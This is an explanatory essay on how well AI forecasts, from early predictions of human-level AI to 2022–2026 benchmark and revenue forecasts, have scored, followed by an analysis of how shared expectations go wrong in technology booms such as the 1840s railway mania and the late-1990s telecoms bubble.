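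The claim about experts came from a spreadsheet error. Katja Grace, who later led the survey of 2,778 researchers, noticed that the public data had no column showing who was an expert. She explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) that the pair had apparently used a column labeled "expert authority" instead. It was one of eight columns recording how each person reached the prediction, and it seems to have marked predictions that rested on expert intuition without further argument.

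An AI researcher who gave reasons could therefore count as a non-expert, and a layperson who deferred to researchers could count as an expert. Kurzweil and Good appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agree that they made this mistake. Their 2014 paper with ÓhÉigeartaigh repeats the claim, which is unreliable there too.

Armstrong then sorted the predictors by who they were:

| Group | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
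|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups' predictions clearly differ, although the samples are small, but this does not show which group is most accurate. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* estimates that the median AGI researcher's predicted date is about two decades earlier than that of the median AI researcher outside AGI. It notes that this could be because optimists choose to work on AGI or because AGI researchers know more.

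AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains that the comparison with failed predictions is also flawed because failed predictions are mostly short ones, since long ones have not had time to fail. If three people in 1980 had predicted AI in 10, 20 and 50 years, the first two predictions would have failed by 2012 and the third would still have been open. If the failed predictions look like the whole collection, the newer predictions must be shorter on average than the older ones. The resemblance therefore does not show that people were repeating the old predictions. Comparing older and newer predictions directly is better evidence, and AI Impacts found that predictions from before and after 2000 had very similar horizons.

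After these corrections, predictors still disagree widely, and over a third of the predictions still put AGI 15 to 25 years away. A forecaster could honestly keep saying "20 years", rather than choosing a date close enough to be exciting and too distant to embarrass them soon. If AGI has a 3.4% chance of arriving each year, however long people have waited, the median is always about 20 years away. But someone who had believed this since 1956 would have given only a 9% chance to 70 years without AGI, and should by now suspect that 3.4% is too high.

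### What past failures say about a new forecast

The record of past forecasts gives only limited support to the common argument that AI predictions have always failed and so the current ones will too. Only 15 of the 95 predictions Armstrong and Sotala collected had failed by 2012, and the predicted dates for most of the rest had not yet passed. In a related collection of 65 forecasts, Muehlhauser found only three made between 1971 and 1992. The AI boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, which were programs for narrow commercial tasks, and few people at the time were promising human-level AI. Muehlhauser also traced 46 of the 65 forecasts to three sources: early AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and one interviewer's series in 2011–2012.

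The failures people remember are not typical even of those forecasts. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* argues that people are more likely to publish a prediction if it gives an early date, and estimates that the median date in public statements is up to a decade earlier than the median date in surveys. Writers then quote the boldest statements. For example, the *Life* quotation became famous, but few people have heard of the 42% who said in 1972 that human-level AI was more than 50 years away.

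A larger problem is that failed early predictions also precede technologies that eventually arrive. Every forecast of AGI by 2025 has failed, but that would be true whether AGI arrives in 2028, in 2090 or never, so the failures alone cannot show which to expect. By 1990, predictions of a computer chess champion had been failing for more than 20 years, yet IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997.

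Seventy years without AGI are some evidence that it is hard to build, and an analyst can turn that evidence into a probability. Past failed forecasts also discredit particular ways of reasoning. Early researchers saw machines do well at chess and logic and inferred that they would soon match the rest of human thought. Anyone who now expects AGI soon because AI has become excellent at mathematics is making a similar inference and needs a further argument that the skill will carry over to other tasks. A forecast based on measured progress across many kinds of work does not depend on that inference, so Simon's failed forecast counts less against it.

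Armstrong and Sotala offer a useful test: whether the forecaster assumes that hard work and resources are enough or that someone must first have a new idea. Many of the predictions they studied extrapolated computing power until it matched the brain, without showing that no new ideas were needed. A forecast based on scaling has the same gap unless the forecaster shows that scaling is enough. If AGI does need new ideas, its date becomes much harder to predict, but not necessarily later. Armstrong and Sotala compare this to predicting a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem from 1859. Mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve a major problem, because they know how hard it is to foresee an insight.

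## How recent AI forecasts have scored

Since 2022, several groups have collected AI forecasts with stated probabilities and deadlines, so analysts can score them without having to interpret phrases like "very likely". Most of these forecasters underestimated how fast AI's abilities would improve. They overestimated some of AI's effects on the wider world and underestimated others.

### The Brier score

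Probability forecasts are usually scored with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a 10% forecast scores (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81 and a 60% forecast scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. If it doesn't happen, the same forecasts score 0.01 and 0.36. Anyone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

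Forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event is 60% likely. If she says 60%, her expected score is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. If she exaggerates and says 90%, it worsens to 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33.

A single bad score is weak evidence that a forecaster is poor, because events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. A forecaster's average score is informative only over many unrelated questions, and AI forecasters have rarely answered enough of those.

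### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting and debating in teams. They finished on October 31, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the 172 questions that had known answers when the institute scored them.

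Four of those questions were about AI benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. MATH contains competition mathematics problems, MMLU contains exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long passages. The fourth asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome. The last two columns show the results of applying the Brier formula to those probabilities, as if each question had a yes-or-no answer.

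| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Superforecasters' Brier score | Experts' Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 0.82 | 0.58 |

Both groups would have scored better by forecasting 50% for every outcome. The same advance in language models produced all four outcomes, so the superforecasters' error was closer to one large mistake than four. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen.

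The experts did better on AI, but this may not be because they understood it better. They also expected faster progress than superforecasters in climate technology, where their forecasts were less accurate. The median expert forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram and the median superforecaster forecast was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, the experts' median was 60 times the true amount and the superforecasters' was 32 times. Specialists may expect more of their own field, which makes their forecasts more accurate when the field does unusually well. On questions in the experts' own fields, the two groups were about equally accurate.

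Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two very simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the algorithm that extended the trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which simple rules predict well. Even so, forecasters who depart from a trend should be able to give a reason.

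### The LEAP panel and Todd's own forecasts

Many forecasters in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) underestimated the pace of AI progress, even though they began forecasting in mid-2025, after ChatGPT and its successors had come out. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported the first three surveys of 339 experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. One question concerned FrontierMath, a benchmark of problems that might each take a mathematics PhD student several days. The median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%.

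Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and expected faster AI progress than most of its members. He forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

The panel did no better with a shorter deadline. In April and May 2026, LEAP asked about METR's 80% time horizon. This is the length of software task that an AI completes four times out of five, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The longest so far was 1.5 hours. For the end of the year, the median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model before the survey closed. Todd had forecast six hours, and in October he thought that was on track.

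In late 2025 the median LEAP expert expected AI to solve 14% of the hard programming problems in the benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. However, a reader replied that the set had only 15 problems, that GPT-5.2 had solved five of them, and that earlier models had already solved three between them. AI reached the 2030 forecast about five years early, but the margin was only a few problems, so the result is weaker evidence than it first appears.

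Bad starting figures can also distort a score. LEAP's organizers told panelists that generative AI had assisted with 2% of US work hours in November 2024, but a revised version of the underlying paper later put the figure between 1.6% and 6.6%. Murphy and colleagues use the midpoint, 4.1%. According to Todd, most forecasters expected 4% by the end of 2025 and the actual figure was 5.7%, so they appear too pessimistic. But they expected use to double from 2%. If the 4.1% baseline is right, use grew by only about 40%, and they overestimated its growth.

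Three of Todd's five formal forecasts fell within his stated intervals, and the other two were much too slow. He gives two main reasons. First, AI progress had sped up in 2024, and because he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, he often chose a forecast midway between it and the old one. Second, he treated equal percentage-point gains on a benchmark as equally hard. On the curve AI was following, going from 2% to 4% was as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a score of 4% can look like almost no progress shortly before AI solves most of the benchmark.

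### Famous problems in mathematics

The largest recorded miss is in mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at top conferences. Their median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054, 30 years after the survey. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, 21 months after the survey.

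It isn't possible to tell from a median alone how surprised the researchers should have been. If a forecaster with a median of 2054 thought the chance was the same every year, she would have given a solution by September 2026 about a 4% chance. If the Navier–Stokes solution is correct, that forecast would score 0.92. Todd had given a solution by December 2027 a 7% chance, which would score 0.86. He calls this estimate "woefully off".

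LEAP's experts look much better on a similar question. In 2025 their median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help solve one, by 2040, which would score 0.16. But the question counted assistance, and its deadline was so distant that an expert who expected success in 2039 gets the same score as one who expected it in 2026. The forecasts also varied widely, with a quarter above 81% and another quarter below 30%.

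In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did foresee the speed. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

Progress was broad as well as fast. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, AI systems won gold but none solved the hardest problem. A year later, several had perfect scores, according to *Hurtling through 2026*, a review of the forecaster Ajeya Cotra's predictions for the year. Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. In 6% of the August preprints, mathematicians credited AI with contributing substantially to the research.

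Todd had expected a wider gap between AI's ability to solve hard problems with known answers and its ability to come up with new ideas. The skill he underestimated was still mathematical, so his error doesn't show that early researchers were right to generalize from chess and logic.

### Forecasters who expected fast progress

If most people underestimated AI progress, those with short timelines might be expected to have forecast best. Epoch AI reviewed forecasts that 421 people, mostly recruited through a newsletter and posts on X, had made for the end of 2025. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

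| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
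| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

This is a good record on benchmarks, and much more balanced than LEAP's. The FrontierMath result is less impressive than it looks because, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24%. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that the median forecast made before that announcement was already too low by the end of 2024, a year before the deadline. People who answered later gave much higher forecasts, and the combined median was almost exactly right.

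*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares the pace of AI progress with the pace predicted in *AI 2027*, a scenario the two co-wrote. In February 2026 they put actual progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, and preliminary data to July raised that to about 75%. Todd's estimate is 70–90%. In the February grading, the mean across individual predictions was 75% and the median was 84%, but Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred a lower figure, which they got by averaging by category first.

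The scenario came out in April 2025, 33 months before the end of 2027. Even at a steady 65% of the predicted pace, the worst grade, an event predicted for the end of 2027 would arrive only about a year and a half late, in mid-2029 (33/0.65 = 51 months after publication). At 90%, it would arrive in spring 2028.

The pace of progress varied widely by measure. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-Bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's revenue slightly beat the forecast, at about $20 billion a year against $18 billion. METR's coding time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace predicted by one of the group's curves and 0.66 times the pace predicted by another, which the group had published by mistake. The pace has also changed over time. By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues judged that AI was speeding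 up AI research by as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later.

### Company leaders

Heads of AI companies have erred in the other direction, by expecting progress too soon. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small scorecard site, lists three such misses for 2025. Amodei had predicted that AI would write 90% of code, OpenAI's Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce, and Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human. The site counts one success in five settled forecasts. It collects the "loudest" predictions and has settled very few, so 20% is not a reliable estimate of how often company leaders are right.

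Some of these verdicts also depend on definitions. Lifland and Kokotajlo describe how general assistants that could book a trip or order food struggled to find users in 2025. But in September of that year, Anthropic reported that its coding agent, Claude Code, was earning revenue at a rate of more than $500 million a year. Programmers were paying for agents to do part of their work, even if few other people were.

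Claims about jobs are harder to score. Altman has said that whole classes of jobs will go away, but he gave no deadline. Murphy and colleagues found in 2025 that AI's overall effects on employment were still small, though they found some evidence of less entry-level hiring in the most exposed occupations.

Todd thinks the leaders were only slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that things they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months. That adds at most a year to a six-month forecast, but the same factor of up to three would move Amodei's January 2025 prediction for the end of 2027 to as late as the end of 2033. Todd doesn't claim that the rule extends that far, and nobody has tested it over such a long period.

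### Intervals that were too narrow

A forecaster can be overconfident in either direction. Carlini (2025), a computer security researcher, asked his readers 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. For many of the questions, he asked for a range that the reader was 90% sure would contain the answer. Nine in ten of these ranges should contain it.

In one question, Carlini asked readers to predict what share of human participants the best AI would beat in a programming contest. A range of 0% to 100% would have been certain to contain the result, but readers gave ranges so narrow and so far apart that no possible result could fall inside more than half of them. Carlini could therefore tell that readers were overconfident before he knew the result.

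Carlini found the same pattern across his questions, both in people who expected AGI soon and in those who thought language models would never be useful. A few were 90% sure that the most valuable AI company would be worth between $300 billion and $500 billion. OpenAI reached the top of that range in October 2025. Carlini had not graded the answers when he published them, so the test shows that many ranges were too narrow, but not which camp was closer to the truth.

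### Benchmarks and effects

Forecasters may guess too low on one kind of question and too high on another, and pooling the questions can hide both errors. In 2019, Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, commissioned AI forecasts from Metaculus, a site that combines its users' predictions. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. The forecasts showed no bias overall, but they were too low for benchmarks and too high for computing power and numbers of research papers. Forecasts of economic indicators were slightly too high, but chance could explain the difference.

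This fits the idea that AI does well on tests long before it changes much else. But some of the measures were poor guides to AI progress. For example, the computing questions included a list of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations.

Revenue, however, has since exceeded forecasts. In Epoch AI's review, even the bullish forecasters expected only about half the $30.4 billion in revenue that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reached in 2025. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure, because annualized revenue was actually about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. But even a forecast that revenue would triple from there would have given only $19.2 billion. According to Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* projected only $38 billion for its largest company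 in September 2026, when Anthropic was at about $65 billion. Todd thinks his own forecast for the end of the year, $225 billion across the leading companies, may be too high.

"Economic effects" is too broad a category. Forecasters greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue but overestimated the rise in public concern about technology. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. An analyst should correct each kind of forecast using its own record, because errors on revenue are weak evidence about when whole occupations will disappear.

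Forecasts of risk were mixed. Epoch AI's respondents gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its official rating of its models' cybersecurity risk from low to medium, 65% for the same change in autonomy, and 30% that it would raise its rating for biological, chemical and similar weapons from medium to high. All three happened. The three forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as forecasting 50% for each. Respondents particularly underestimated how much AI could help people without expertise create biological, chemical and similar weapons.

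Investment and geopolitics seem to be harder to forecast than AI technology and the companies that build it. The State of AI Report, an annual review, graded its own 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025 as 33 right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong. In an analysis of the predictions made up to 2024, with half credit for partial successes, it scored 75% on AI products and companies, 63% on research, and 38% on both investment and geopolitics, which had only four predictions each. Many of the misses had the right direction but were too early. In 2018, for example, the report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the US–China trade dispute within a year. It graded that a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the center of American export controls.

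### From 18 months to the date of AGI

Scoring forecasts before their deadlines makes forecasters seem to have underestimated progress more than they did. When AI reached 94% on FrontierMath, it showed that a forecast of 75% by 2030 was too low, but a forecast for 2030 that is too high can't be proved wrong until then. Todd's October 2026 scoring includes some forecasts whose deadlines haven't passed, which may explain part of the imbalance he found. Epoch AI's forecasts had all reached their deadline, and their errors were more balanced, although this may also be because its respondents were unusually bullish.

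The questions are also not fully independent of each other. A better generation of models raises scores in mathematics, programming and computer use together, so a forecaster who misjudges that generation gets the questions on all three wrong. Question writers tend to choose benchmarks that AI companies are already trying to beat, and progress on those is likely to be faster than on work that nobody has turned into a test, such as managing a project for a year.

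Forecasters' short-term accuracy has so far revealed little about who is right in the long term. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about long-term risk. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about as well as people who expected them later. Forecasters can agree on next year's benchmark scores but disagree about what the scores mean. According to Epoch AI, that disagreement is a crucial difference between Lifland and Erdil.

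*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) notes that there is little evidence that superforecasters' skill on other questions extends to technical fields or distant dates. Their long-range answers in 2022 were also hard to reconcile. In the XPT, a forecasting tournament, their median forecast was a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. In a survey soon afterwards, they gave AGI only a 13% chance by 2070. The survey defined AGI differently, which may explain some of the gap.

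Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now forecast as well as the best humans on traditional questions such as elections. But nobody yet knows how quickly their advantage shrinks on other kinds of question, so asking an AI when AGI will arrive doesn't avoid the difficulty of predicting it.

The tournament's next batch of answers, due in 2030, will help distinguish superforecasters' accuracy from AI experts' only if the result is unexpected. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists by then, and AI experts gave 9%. They will score 0.98 and 0.83 respectively if he does, and both will score below 0.01 if he doesn't.

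## How a shared expectation goes wrong in a technology boom

The superforecasters who gave low odds to four AI milestones in 2022 made something closer to one mistake than four separate ones. Hundreds of people can likewise repeat a single error. Agreement among a hundred people is strong evidence if they studied the question separately, but if they mostly watched each other, it may be weaker evidence than the opinions of two people who worked independently.

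### The information cascade

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) sets out the standard model of this problem. The people in the model reason sensibly and have no desire to conform. An information cascade begins when their best choice is to copy those who went before them, whatever their own evidence suggests.

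Suppose people decide one after another whether to invest in a new technology, which is equally likely to be good or bad. Each has a private piece of evidence that is right 70% of the time. Each can see what earlier people did but not why. Anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin.

1. The first person follows her signal.
2. The second person can work out what the first person's signal was. If his own signal agrees with it, he does the same as she did. If it disagrees, the two cancel out and he tosses a coin.
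3. Suppose both invested. That happens 59.5% of the time if the technology is good and 19.5% of the time if it is bad, so it favors "good" by 3.05 to 1. If the third person's own signal is bad, it favors "bad" by only 2.33 to 1 (70% to 30%). She still sees a 57% chance that the technology is good, so she invests whatever her signal.
4. The fourth person knows that the third would have invested anyway and learns nothing from her choice. He is in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him.

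If the first two people make opposite choices, those choices cancel out and the third person is in the same position as the first. After two people, the group has a 59.5% chance of being in a correct cascade, a 19.5% chance of being in a wrong one and a 21% chance of still being undecided. An undecided group faces the same odds with the next pair, so the final chance of a wrong cascade is 19.5/(59.5 + 19.5), or about 25%.

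The choices of a thousand investors in such a cascade favor "good" by only 3.05 to 1. Two good signals from people who had never met would favor it by 5.4 to 1. If 101 people had instead shared their signals and gone with the majority, they would have been wrong less than once in 10,000 tries.

A group can make worse decisions when the first person to choose is better informed than the rest. If her signal is 71% accurate and everyone else's is 70%, the second person copies her even when his own signal contradicts her choice. Everyone after him does the same, so the whole group is wrong whenever she is, which is 29% of the time.

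Cascades are also fragile because they rest on little evidence. After two people have invested, one piece of bad public news is enough to make the next person consult his own evidence again, even if the news is slightly less reliable than a single private signal. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that when signals are 75% accurate, an average of ten public releases per thousand people raises the chance of ending in the correct cascade from 81% to 98%. They also describe a possible real case, a New Mexico village where the share of growers planting a hybrid corn rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% two years later. The corn yielded three times as much as the old seed, but the villagers decided it tasted worse.

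The cascade model assumes that people make a yes-or-no choice and that others can't see their reasons, as when a company decides whether to build a factory. It fits much less well when a forecaster publishes a probability of 63% and explains it, because that reveals far more. When people can choose from a continuous range of actions, they generally converge on the right one. Romano's *Informational cascades in financial economics* also reports experiments suggesting that traders herd less when prices are free to move. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2024), a review of 30 years of this research, concludes that watching others can pool information efficiently or stop people learning altogether. When people agree, an analyst therefore has to find out how much of each other's reasoning they could see.

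### Agreeing to protect a reputation or make money

People may also go along with a forecast they privately doubt. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, modeled managers who care about looking competent. The key assumption, as Moreno de Barreda (2011) summarizes it in *Reputational Herding*, is that able managers receive information about the same truth, while poor ones receive unrelated noise. Two managers who make the same choice therefore look more able than two who differ. If the investment then fails, they share the blame, and observers can attribute the failure to bad luck. A manager may therefore do better to follow others, even with good private reasons to dissent.

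Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed that managers in Scharfstein and Stein's model will usually herd even if able managers' signals are not correlated. The incentive to herd is therefore more general than Scharfstein and Stein thought. An AI forecaster who predicts AGI in 2035 when everyone else does risks little, but one who predicts 2028 or 2070 could be alone in looking foolish.

Investors may also act against their beliefs because a bubble can be profitable until it bursts. Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004), in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, examined the shareholdings of 53 hedge fund managers from 1998 to 2000. Technology stocks made up a larger share of these managers' stock holdings than of the market, although the prevailing theory held that sophisticated investors like them would sell overpriced shares and push prices back down. Their exposure peaked in September 1999, about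 six months before prices did, and they tended to sell individual stocks before those stocks fell. A portfolio copying their Nasdaq technology holdings would have beaten similar stocks by about 4.5% a quarter.

The managers seem to have bought even though they knew prices were too high. No single fund could have ended the bubble, since even the largest rarely had more than $20 billion and Nasdaq stocks were worth over $5 trillion. Tiger Management, which had the least exposure to technology among the large funds, closed before the crash that would have proved it right. The study is mostly descriptive and cannot show what each manager believed, but it gives good reason not to treat investments, including today's spending on AI, as sincere long-term forecasts.

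### Expectations that help to fulfill themselves

In the cascade model, what people think of a technology doesn't affect how good it is. How good a real technology becomes often does depend on people's expectations, because they determine where money and talent go. The introduction to *Bubbles and Crashes*, a book on technology investment, argues that the stories entrepreneurs tell shape the future as well as interpret the present. Researchers in the sociology of expectations study this effect, and their favorite example is Moore's law.

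In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year and predicted that this would continue for a decade. In 1975 he changed the forecast to a doubling every two years. The forecast came true partly because the chip industry acted on it. By the 1990s the industry was using it as a timetable. Companies published joint roadmaps setting out what each generation of chips would need and when, and equipment makers worked to those dates because they expected chipmakers to be ready. A chipmaker that planned for slower progress expected to lose to rivals that didn't.

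But physics also allowed chips to keep improving for several decades. Researchers in nuclear fusion have shared optimistic timetables too, and commercial fusion still did not arrive on schedule. A shared expectation can speed up a technology when the people who hold it control what is missing. A widespread belief in early AGI could do this by attracting money, computing power and researchers, but if a new idea is also needed, the belief would not guarantee that someone finds it.

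When an expectation works this way, people's agreement is evidence about the outcome and also helps cause it. Agreement can create supply much more easily than demand, because investors who believe in a network can pay to build it but can't make customers use it.

### Four outcomes to keep separate

People often say that a boom was "right" or "wrong", which merges at least four questions. The answers differ even among famous failures.

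| Boom | Did the technology work? | Did it arrive on time? | Did demand appear? | Did investors profit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1840s | Yes | No, the full network took until the 1920s | Yes, decades late | Mostly not |
| Telecoms, late 1990s | Yes | Yes | It grew fast, but far more slowly than claimed | Mostly not |
| AI research, 1960s and early 1970s | Rarely, with the methods of the time | No | Governments were the main customers | Few had invested |
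| Expert systems, 1980s | On narrow tasks | In part | For a few years | Makers of specialized computers mostly lost |

### The railway mania of the 1840s

British railways in 1845 were a proven technology, with 2,441 miles of track and revenue of £6.1 million a year. Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, infers what investors expected. Enthusiasts talked of a network of 20,000 to 30,000 miles by about 1850, and the plans made financial sense only if annual revenue reached roughly £60 million. Investors were in effect assuming that ten times as much railway would earn about as much per mile as the existing lines, which already served the best routes.

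The expectation did get railways built. Investment peaked in 1847 at £44 million, or 7.3% of GDP, and nearly all of it came from individuals, including Charles Darwin and the Brontë sisters. But revenue per mile fell by more than a quarter between 1845 and 1848, and total revenue in 1852 was £15 million. Charlotte Brontë wrote in 1849 that her £50 shares had risen to £120 and then fallen to £20.

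Investors could have seen the problem with simple arithmetic. Revenue of £60 million would have been more than 10% of GDP and about as much as the country paid in national taxes. Odlyzko compares this to a plan to seat at least 150,000 people in a ballpark built for 50,000. Almost nobody checked, because investors and critics were preoccupied with whether the country could afford to build the lines. Some economic historians don't accept that the market was irrational and explain share prices at the time by dividends, growth and risk.

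The enthusiasts were right about the technology in the long run. Britain had about 24,000 miles of railway by the early 1920s, and revenue reached £109 million in 1905, well above what the investors of 1845 had counted on. Odlyzko also thinks it is easy to argue that the mania was good for the British economy as a whole. Someone who predicted in 1845 that railways would transform the country would have been right, but could still have lost most of her savings by investing in them.

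### Internet traffic that doubled every 100 days

In the late 1990s, telecoms companies spent heavily on fiber-optic networks because they believed internet traffic was doubling every three or four months. Odlyzko found in *Internet growth* that traffic had grown that fast only in 1995 and 1996. From 1997 it roughly doubled each year. Over three years, doubling every 100 days multiplies traffic by nearly 2,000, compared with eight for doubling every year.

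In April 1998 the US Department of Commerce published a paper that repeated the claim and credited it to UUNET, one of the largest internet carriers. In *off-topic: historical query concerning the Internet bubble* (2010), a message to a mailing list for network engineers, Odlyzko traced the department's reference to a paper by the software company Inktomi, which attributed the figure to UUNET's Mike O'Dell. In a follow-up message, he added that O'Dell and another UUNET executive had mostly been talking about the capacity of UUNET's own network, not about traffic on the whole internet. Government officials, executives and investors had all repeated one company's figure, and many of them had misunderstood it.

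Few people could check the figure directly. The government had published good statistics until 1995, when it stopped running the main US network and the data came to belong to private carriers. The internet measurement group CAIDA noted that true growth figures took five years to emerge. Sidak, an economist, argues that rival carriers could reasonably believe the false traffic reports of WorldCom, UUNET's owner, because WorldCom dominated the business and regulators oversaw it.

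That excuse is only partly convincing, because anyone could have done the arithmetic. Odlyzko took the traffic at the end of 1994 and doubled it every three months until the end of 2000, which multiplied it by about 17 million. Even with 500 million users, a generous estimate, each would have had to average 1.5 million bits per second, day and night. Most people then had modems that carried at most 28,000 bits per second, and typically used them for less than an hour a day.

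The networks worked, and companies built them on time. Demand doubled every year, much faster than for any other communications service, but business plans relied on it growing at least eightfold, and the industry collapsed. In October 2002 Michael Powell, chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, put the damage at nearly 500,000 jobs and $2 trillion of market value, with more than 60 bankruptcies (*Remarks of Michael K. Powell*, 2002). Noam (2006) gives a worldwide loss of $4 trillion in stock values.

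### Two collapses in AI funding

The first AI boom depended on far fewer people. In 1966 a committee advising the US government reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and agencies stopped most of their funding for it. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council that no part of AI had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. Britain then stopped funding AI research at all but a few universities. DARPA, the US defense research agency, also cut its AI funding, partly because Congress had told the military to fund work with a direct military use.

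DARPA's speech recognition program shows that a project can hit its target and still lose its funding. The agency asked for a system that could understand connected speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words. In 1976 a system called Harpy did so, but only for sentences that followed a very restricted grammar, and DARPA did not fund a successor.

Such a quick change of mood looks like a fragile cascade broken by public news, in this case Lighthill's report. A simpler explanation is that a handful of agencies paid for most AI research, so confidence could seem widespread when only a few officials held it, and could disappear when they changed their minds.

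The second boom had real customers. Digital Equipment Corporation used an expert system called XCON to work out which parts each computer order needed, and estimates put the savings at tens of millions of dollars a year. Other companies set up AI departments. Governments also copied each other. Japan launched an ambitious "Fifth Generation" computing project in 1982, and the United States and Britain had large programs of their own by the following year.

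XCON's success did not generalize as companies hoped. Expert systems were expensive to keep up to date and failed on cases their designers had not foreseen. In 1987 the market for Lisp machines, computers designed for AI programs, collapsed because ordinary workstations could do the same work for less. Japan's project ended in the early 1990s without achieving its most ambitious goals. Buyers did want software that automates office decisions, but they chose cheaper products, and the early suppliers of AI hardware got little of their business.

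### When everyone expects too little

Shared expectations can be just as wrong by being too low. In 2009 the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar power capacity, and the International Energy Agency, whose figures governments and companies rely on, projected 244 gigawatts by 2030. Capacity passed that level in 2016 and reached about 1,400 gigawatts by the end of 2023. The projection implied growth of about 12% a year, but capacity grew by about 34% a year through 2023.

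For years, the IEA's annual outlook projected that new solar installations would level off or grow slowly, even as they kept rising. The forecasters updated the starting point each time but kept assuming that growth was about to slow. Solar panels get cheaper as manufacturers make more of them, and lower prices lead people to buy more. A forecast that leaves out this loop will be too low again the next year.

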